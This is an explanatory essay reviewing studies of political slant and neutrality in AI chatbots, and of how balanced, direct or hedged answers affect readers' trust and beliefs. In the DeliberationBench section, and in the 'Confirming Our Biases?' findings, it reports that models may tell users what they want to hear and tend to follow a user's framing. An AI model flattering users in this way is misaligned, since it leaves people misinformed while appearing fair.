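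In October, Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) presented a study of just over 148,000 texts from before the Swedish election. The researchers gave six models 77 writing tasks, such as analyses, opinion pieces and social media posts, on each of 107 political issues. They classified each text as positive, negative or neutral towards the proposal and compared the results with the parties' positions. The models didn't favour any party and were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, while Grok differed from the other models on migration, crime and gender.

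Part of the difference comes from where each country's political centre lies. The Post counted support for single-payer healthcare as left-leaning, but tax-funded healthcare is barely controversial in Sweden, so the same text could count as left-wing in one test and moderate in the other. The Swedish method could also make models look more central than they are. The models had to argue for a proposal in some tasks and against it in others, and they largely did, so those texts would tend to cancel out in an average. A model that is left-wing on some issues and right-wing on others would also score near the middle.

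The tests also measured different things. The Post checked whether an answer contained arguments from both sides, but including both doesn't always make an answer better. Gemini was the only model to offer an argument for using the US military to conquer new territory, and it received a better score for doing so. The Decoder objects that some of the right-leaning positions conflict with scientific consensus or universal human rights, so a model could look more balanced by being less accurate.

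A Danish study was less reassuring than the Swedish one. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026), the team tested several leading chatbots in February and March and concluded that the chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice. In its research brief, the team asked who ChatGPT would vote for, which is a different question from whether its essays lean to one side.

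### How much depends on the format

The most serious criticism of the Post's test is that it limited every answer to 30 words, which may leave room for a model's main argument but not for the reply to it. A critic repeated the test with the original instructions and got similar results, then removed the instructions step by step.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
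|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | About 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No special instructions | 34% | 9% |
| Also without fringe questions | 16% | 0% |

The last row includes only questions on which at least 30 per cent of each party supports its side's answer. By that row, most of the one-sidedness has disappeared, so the Post's figures are a poor guide to what people normally read.

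But the word limit only partly explains why models left out one side. Both sides of the carbon tax debate fit in 26 words: "Supporters say a carbon tax makes polluters pay for the harm they cause. Opponents say it raises household bills and gives the state too much power." Gemini included both sides under the same limit almost every time. The limit also doesn't explain why the other models usually left out the right. Because a short answer has room only for what a model treats as most important, it can reveal a preference that a longer answer would hide.

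The critic's own results support this. On the questions that remained in the last row, GPT-5.5 included arguments from both sides 81 per cent of the time, yet 73 per cent of its answers showed at least some preference for the left, compared with 30 per cent of Claude's. Longer answers therefore supplied most of the missing arguments but did not correct the unequal treatment of the arguments they included.

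*Confirming Our Biases?* used a stronger restriction, forcing models to answer yes or no. It collected 14,400 answers to prompts in which a user stated a belief and then asked about it, for example whether abortion is totally justified. Some prompts also told the model to focus on evidence for or against the user's belief. The answers tended to follow the prompt's framing, even on factual subjects such as physics.

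This format works for testing whether a user can push a model into denying that gravity makes things fall. It works much less well for measuring neutrality on abortion, because it rules out the balanced answer that most developers want, and a model that says "yes" may only be following the instructions. Törnberg and Schimmel's multiple-choice questions have the same weakness, so their results are better evidence of how easily models adjust to a user than of what models would write in an ordinary conversation.

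Small changes in the wording of a request can change a model's scores. In Phan and colleagues' test, Grok 4.1 Fast scored 71 per cent on Sentiment Consistency when the prompt was "Argue that" something is good or bad, but 18 per cent when it was "Tell me how" good or bad something is. Claude Opus 4.7's helpfulness score fell from 90 to 39 per cent with the same change. Claude's lower score isn't necessarily a fault. "Argue that socialism is good" clearly asks for one side, while "Tell me how good socialism is" could come from someone who wants an honest assessment, and a good answer to that person would include a few caveats.

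## How neutral answers affect trust and belief

The dispute about neutrality is largely about how answers affect readers, but tests of slant, balance and coverage mostly examine the answers themselves. Defenders of neutrality expect it to earn readers' trust, and critics expect it to leave them misinformed. Both could be right, because a reader can trust a source and approve of its answer but still end up with a false belief.

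If a model tells someone who doubts that humans are warming the planet that scientists disagree about the causes, that person might be pleased and think the model fair, but they would still be wrong. If the model instead says that humans are warming the planet and gives the evidence, the answer might irritate them and still change their mind. The neutral answer would therefore score better in a survey of approval but worse in a test of knowledge.

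### Which answers readers find slanted

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall studied perceived slant by asking 10,007 Americans to evaluate 18 anonymised answers each, for a total of 180,126 evaluations (Polarization Research Lab, *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs*, 2025). The answers came from 24 models and covered 30 political topics.

Harrison (2025) reports in *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* that Republicans and Democrats both thought nearly all the models leaned left on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans saw a bigger slant, but Democrats also saw one in models from seven of the eight companies. The perceived slant was strongest for OpenAI, at four times that for Google. In a rerun in late summer 2025, Grok ranked as the most left-leaning instead.

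One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable", and didn't mention victims' families or deterrence. Readers thought this answer leaned left. They rated an answer from a Google model as neutral after the researchers instructed the model to take a neutral stance. That answer gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that the states remain divided.

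Across the study, the instruction to be neutral reduced the slant that readers perceived, particularly among Republicans. Readers also rated the neutral answers as higher in quality and were more likely to trust them. Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. Because the researchers changed the answers, these results are better evidence than the link between perceived slant and quality in the ordinary answers, since people may call an answer unslanted because they like it.

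It is less clear which change earned the trust. The neutral answers contained more arguments from both sides, but also more words like "balance", "careful" and "complex". A model can add those words without becoming any fairer. The small Llama model, for example, introduced its analysis of the war in Gaza as objective and then gave a verdict. Developers can't easily use another model to check for fairness, because models' ratings of slant often differ from those of Americans, according to *AI's Political Architecture*.

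Hall adds that people may consider a factually wrong answer neutral, or a correct one not neutral. The study can't show how often this happens because its questions were mainly about values. Hall and colleagues plan to test questions where the facts are clear, and Hall suspects that readers may find the tone of "I'll just tell you facts" itself biased.

### Maximum equal approval

An answer such as a refusal can have no perceived slant and still be useless. Stray and colleagues therefore define neutrality by approval from both sides. They look for the answer with the highest approval that is equal on both sides, which they call maximum equal approval.

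The definition uses the Pareto frontier, an idea from economics. An answer is on the frontier if no other answer gets more approval from one side without losing some from the other. Suppose supporters and opponents of a carbon tax rate six answers on a scale from 0 to 1. The scores are invented.

| Answer | Supporters | Opponents | Gap | On the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech for the tax | 0.76 | 0.46 | 0.30 | Yes |
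| Explanation that leans towards the tax | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.14 | Yes |
| Good case for each side | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.02 | Yes |
| Speech against the tax | 0.45 | 0.77 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Vague remarks about complexity | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | No |
| Refusal | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0 | No |

The vague answer and the refusal have no gap, but both sides prefer the answer that makes a good case for each, so neither is on the frontier. Of the four answers that are, the one with the smallest gap wins. If $s_1(y)$ and $s_2(y)$ are the two sides' scores for answer $y$, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the frontier, the winner is

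$$y^* = \arg\min_{y \in \mathcal{P}} \bigl|s_1(y) - s_2(y)\bigr|$$

Along the frontier, raising one side's approval always lowers the other's, so at most one point can have exactly equal scores. Stray and colleagues expect such a point to exist in theory, because small edits to an answer can shift approval slightly in either direction. In practice, researchers can only choose among the answers they have tested.

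The OvertonScore can only rise as an answer covers more viewpoints, but under maximum equal approval, an added viewpoint counts against the answer if it makes the text tedious or puts off more readers than it pleases.

Treating the sides equally is also a choice that some people would reject. Critics of formal equality argue that treating unequal groups alike preserves the existing balance of power. Stray and colleagues reply that their definition helps minorities, because a small group's approval counts as much as a large group's, and that people often disagree about which side is more powerful. This reply works only for groups that the researchers have recognised as a side. If a study divides people into supporters and opponents of a carbon tax, someone who would prefer tradable permits has no separate score.

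### What both sides approved of

Stray and colleagues tested the idea on 20 American policy issues and released the results as a dataset called PARETO. For each issue they took ten questions that ranged from neutral to strongly charged on either side, nearly all from Reddit posts. They collected eight answers to each question. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT wrote the other three, which were one answer for each side and a balanced answer with a short paragraph from each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs.

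The 7,434 participants stated their own position on four issues and rated one AI answer on each. The ratings measured agreement with the statement "I approve of this AI response", with 0 for "strongly disagree", 0.5 for "neither" and 1 for "strongly agree".

| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side | Issues where it won |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT, balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 | 60% |
| GPT, default | 0.60 | 0.72 | 15% |
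| Gemini, default | 0.62 | 0.69 | 15% |
| Claude, default | 0.64 | 0.70 | 10% |
| Llama, default | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0% |
| Grok, default | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0% |
| GPT, conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 | 0% |
| GPT, liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0% |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. Compared with the same model's default answer, its approval was 0.08 higher among conservatives and 0.03 lower among liberals. Grok's default answer was approved of just as evenly, but both sides liked it less, and it reached the frontier on only one of the 20 issues. A test that measured only the difference between the two sides would have given Grok's default and the balanced answer the same score.

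People slightly preferred answers that took their own side. On average, the balanced answer lost less than 10 per cent of their approval. The loss was much larger on some issues, reaching 26 per cent for conservatives on abortion and 14 per cent for liberals on moving police funding to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute these losses to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all. When people judged whether the answer was fair, the average loss was 2 per cent or less. Many people apparently recognise an answer as fair even when they wish it had agreed with them.

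The ratings were lukewarm. A score of 0.68 falls between "neither" and "agree", and average scores from either side rarely went above 0.70. Answers also got lower ratings when the question was politically charged, which a study using only carefully worded survey questions would not have shown.

Participants strongly disliked 4 per cent of the balanced answers, compared with 7 per cent of the default answers and 14 per cent of the one-sided answers. When they explained why they disliked a balanced answer, they complained of false both-sidesism more often than usual. One participant wrote about school vouchers, "There are not two sides of this coin", and said that people with other views were simply wrong.

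Whether the state should pay for private schooling is largely a question of values, and many people support vouchers, so presenting both sides isn't quite the false balance that newspapers produced on climate change. The complaint shows how strongly the participant felt, and a developer who tried to satisfy it would have to leave out a widely held view. But the same words would be a fair criticism of a balanced answer about whether vaccines cause autism, so developers can't tell from complaints alone where they have balanced too much.

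### Whether approval would favour the truth

Stray and colleagues tested their method only on value questions and left to future work whether it would also encourage accuracy. They hope that readers would penalize misleading arguments and find sound arguments more persuasive than the weak ones beside them, and so end up with more accurate beliefs.

Readers may not punish misleading arguments, however, when their own side rejects a settled fact. Suppose that two groups rate answers about the cause of global warming, and that their ratings look like this invented example:

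| Answer | People who accept the human cause | People who doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes. The evidence is very strong, and here it is." | 0.85 | 0.42 |
| "Many scientists think so, but others disagree." | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Both answers are on the frontier, since each is the favourite of one group. The method would choose the second, misleading answer because the gap between the groups' scores is smaller. It would choose the accurate answer only if the doubters approved of good evidence against their own view, or if the other group rated the misleading answer so low that its scores became less equal than the accurate answer's. Either could happen. Stray and colleagues cite research in which political motives improved fact-checking by the public, presumably because partisans look hard for the other side's errors. But nobody has tested whether this effect would be enough to make the method choose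 the accurate answer.

Asking readers to rate an answer's accuracy might not measure what they learn from it. Participants' ratings of approval, fairness, bias and inclusion rose and fell together, and earlier studies of news found the same for ratings of accuracy, honesty and objectivity. Readers who call an answer accurate may be expressing much the same attitude as those who say they approve of it. To find out whether an answer informs people, researchers have to test readers' beliefs before and after they read it.

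### Accurate histories that shift opinions

A neutral model can change people's political views. Stray and colleagues point out that a model that never did so would have to hide the facts most likely to change them. It matters whether readers change their minds because of the evidence or because of the way the model frames it.

In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) studied how framing affects opinions among 1,912 Americans. Participants read about the 1919 Seattle general strike and 1968 student protests demanding courses on the history of ethnic minorities. Some read Wikipedia's accounts. Others read GPT-4o's default summaries, or summaries that the researchers had prompted GPT-4o to frame in a liberal or conservative way. All the summaries were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions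 on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Text | Average opinion afterwards |
|---|---|
| Conservative framing | 3.36 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 |
| GPT-4o's default | 3.57 |
| Liberal framing | 3.67 |

Compared with Wikipedia, the default summaries moved readers' opinions 0.10 points to the left, equivalent to one reader in ten moving one step. The effect is small, but it is about half that of a deliberately liberal summary, and readers saw no instruction or open argument to warn them of a slant. Participants who read conservative summaries became more conservative on average, but the change was statistically significant only among those who already leaned conservative.

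The result for the default summaries is fairly fragile. When the researchers analysed liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, the default had no statistically significant effect on any group. They had also deliberately chosen obscure events. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that well-known events such as the attacks of 11 September 2001 would probably have shown no effect, because people already have firm opinions about them. In Yale University's *AI’s hidden bias* (2026), Karell suggests that small effects could add up for frequent chatbot users. That is possible, but the experiment covered a single sitting and so did not test it.

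Wikipedia is also only a comparison, and its accounts could be slanted themselves. The main results were not about whether readers learned the facts. The experiment shows that two accurate texts can leave people with slightly different political views, so checking every sentence for errors isn't enough to establish that an answer is neutral.

### Comparing chatbots with deliberative polls

If some influence is unavoidable, developers need a way to tell good influence from bad. *DeliberationBench*, by Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), uses deliberative polls as the standard. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens states its views, reads balanced briefing materials, discusses the issues in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then states its views again. People who disagree about taxes may still agree that this is a fair way for someone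 to change their mind about taxes.

The researchers took 65 proposals from four American polls held between 2019 and 2023, on subjects such as tax reform, energy and how chatbots should behave. They randomly assigned 4,088 Americans to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. About three-quarters discussed the proposals with their assigned model, and the rest talked about travel. The discussions lasted ten minutes on average.

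About 44 per cent of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Average opinion on the proposals tended to move in the same direction as it had in the polls. People who had talked about travel showed no such pattern, so using a chatbot doesn't explain it alone.

The average distance between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10 in the polls, but it was almost unchanged after the chatbot conversations, at 0.03 points wider. Opinions overall became slightly more spread out after the conversations, although the difference from the travel group was not statistically significant. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear, which a room full of people who disagree would not do. They didn't test this explanation, but it would fit the finding that models cover fewer opposing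 views once a user has revealed a belief.

The six models also had similar effects on opinion, though users rated them very differently. Participants found DeepSeek's model accurate, compelling and enjoyable, and rated GPT-5 significantly lower on most of these qualities. This is further evidence that users' approval of an answer is a poor predictor of its effect on their views.

Agreement with a deliberative poll doesn't prove that a model reasons well or tells the truth. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that models could move people in the right direction with faulty or one-sided arguments. They would treat a mismatch with the polls as a reason to investigate, and they don't want developers to train models to match the polls more closely. On a settled question, a test of factual knowledge would be a more direct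 check.

### Correcting false beliefs with evidence

Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer to measuring accuracy. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot substantially reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, although many psychologists had thought that evidence alone would do little. Participants described a theory they believed and explained why, and the chatbot argued against their reasons.

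Participants had been told that the chatbot was neutral, and it was also polite, fluent and long-winded, so any of these features could have caused the effect. A follow-up, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026), changed them one at a time. In its two experiments, 2,193 Americans rated their belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, starting at about 81 on average.

| Version | Experiment | Average fall in belief |
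|---|---|---|
| Standard conversation | 1 | 10.9 |
| Told that the AI would try to change their mind | 1 | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 1 | 11.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 1 | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 1 | 13.8 |
| AI instructed to persuade without facts or reasoning | 1 | 3.8 |
| Standard conversation | 2 | 14.6 |
| One message tailored to the person | 2 | 11.8 |
| Conversation about an unrelated subject | 2 | 1.4 |

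Removing the facts and reasoning was the only change that made a clear difference. Without them, the chatbot still said that the theory was false but relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, and it had about a third of the usual effect. A plain "that is false" from a machine is a fairly weak correction, so a direct answer needs to include its reasons.

The version that informed people without trying to persuade them suggests that a developer could remove the persuasive aim, as most neutral defaults do, and lose little or no effectiveness as long as the chatbot still presents the counterevidence. A moderate loss remains possible, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least about 6 or 7 points. The version that announced its aim shows that the chatbot didn't need to pose as neutral either.

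The effect was large for such a short conversation, but most people kept their belief. In the first experiment, 16.5 per cent of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after the standard conversation. In the second, 23.1 per cent did, compared with 1.5 per cent of those who had talked about something else. The researchers measured belief immediately afterwards, so these experiments don't show how long the change lasted.

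Weakening a belief makes people more accurate only if the belief was false. Some conspiracies have been real, and a model with bad information could use the same method to talk people out of true beliefs.

### When readers think the model is biased

Trust in AI seems to help correct mistaken beliefs, but it isn't essential. Costello and colleagues combined their new data with the 2024 experiments and found that the more people trusted AI, the more they changed their minds. People with fairly low trust still moved about 11 points more than a comparison group.

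A reputation for political bias does more damage. For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on at least one of six questions. For example, some believed that trade deficits shrink national wealth or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the economists' view.

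Before the conversation, some participants read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other party's side. The strongest version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Without any warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, or 28 per cent less. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4 to 22.1 per cent.

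The warned participants wrote more and argued back more, as people tend to do when they feel they are defending their side. A milder message, which said that models have biases and that companies try to correct them, did less harm than the warnings about the other party. People seem to resist an opponent more than an open attempt at persuasion, which may explain why participants in the conspiracy experiments didn't mind hearing that the chatbot wanted to change their minds.

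These results support the defenders of neutrality on an important point, since a model corrects fewer errors when people think it favours the other party. But the experiment changed the model's reputation, not its instructions, so it doesn't show that more balanced answers would improve that reputation or correct as many errors as direct arguments do. Even after the strongest warning, the direct arguments kept 72 per cent of their effect.

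### Hedged and confident wording

For *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) showed 304 people answers that were hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly"), with either a little supporting detail or a lot. Half the tasks involved checking facts, and the other half judging opinions taken from Reddit.

Detailed answers in a plain tone changed beliefs the most. Emphatic answers also pulled people towards the AI's position, but were less likely to make them switch sides. When the AI hedged, people were more likely to move away from its position, partly because they had misread which side it was on.

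On the factual tasks the AI was always right, and people's accuracy rose from 63.3 to 80.0 per cent after they read its answers. Any hedge that made people resist an answer therefore also made them less accurate. The experiment can't show whether hedging helps when a model is wrong, but other studies cited by Wu and colleagues found that it does. For settled facts, the results favour a plain statement with evidence over a nervous or boastful answer.

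### Balanced or direct

None of these experiments tests whether balanced and direct answers lead readers to different beliefs. Costello and colleagues included no balanced version, Wu and colleagues varied confidence and detail, and Stray and colleagues measured approval. No published chatbot experiment seems to make this comparison. The closest evidence is Koehler's finding that two opposing quotations gave readers a less clear impression of an expert consensus.

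The existing results do suggest how well a balanced answer would have to perform. Suppose that a share $q$ of readers think the model is biased against them, and that this weakens a direct correction by 28 per cent, as in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment. Suppose also that every reader would trust a balanced answer, but that it has only a fraction $r$ of the direct answer's full effect because it gives space to the false claim. The balanced answer then corrects more error overall only if

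$$r > 1 - 0.28\,q$$

The balanced answer has to keep more than 86 per cent of the effect if half the readers see bias, and more than 72 per cent if all of them do. Those thresholds are hard to meet for an answer that also includes arguments for the false claim, and they rest on the generous assumption that balance would remove all distrust.

The calculation leaves out people who stop using the model. DiGiuseppe and Robison's warnings also made participants less willing to discuss politics and economics with an AI again, and a model can't correct people who no longer use it. If half the readers see bias and a fifth of those stop using the model, the threshold falls from 86 to about 79 per cent. Over months of use, the number who leave could matter more than the effect of any single answer.

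A useful experiment would give people one of three answers to the same settled question. The first would state the fact and the evidence, and the second would present both sides. The third would give the same evidence as the first, but in the even, unpersuasive tone that readers associate with neutrality. The researchers would test people's beliefs immediately and again some weeks later, and record who came back to ask another question. The third answer may well do best, since telling the chatbot to inform instead of persuade made it little or no less effective in the conspiracy experiments.
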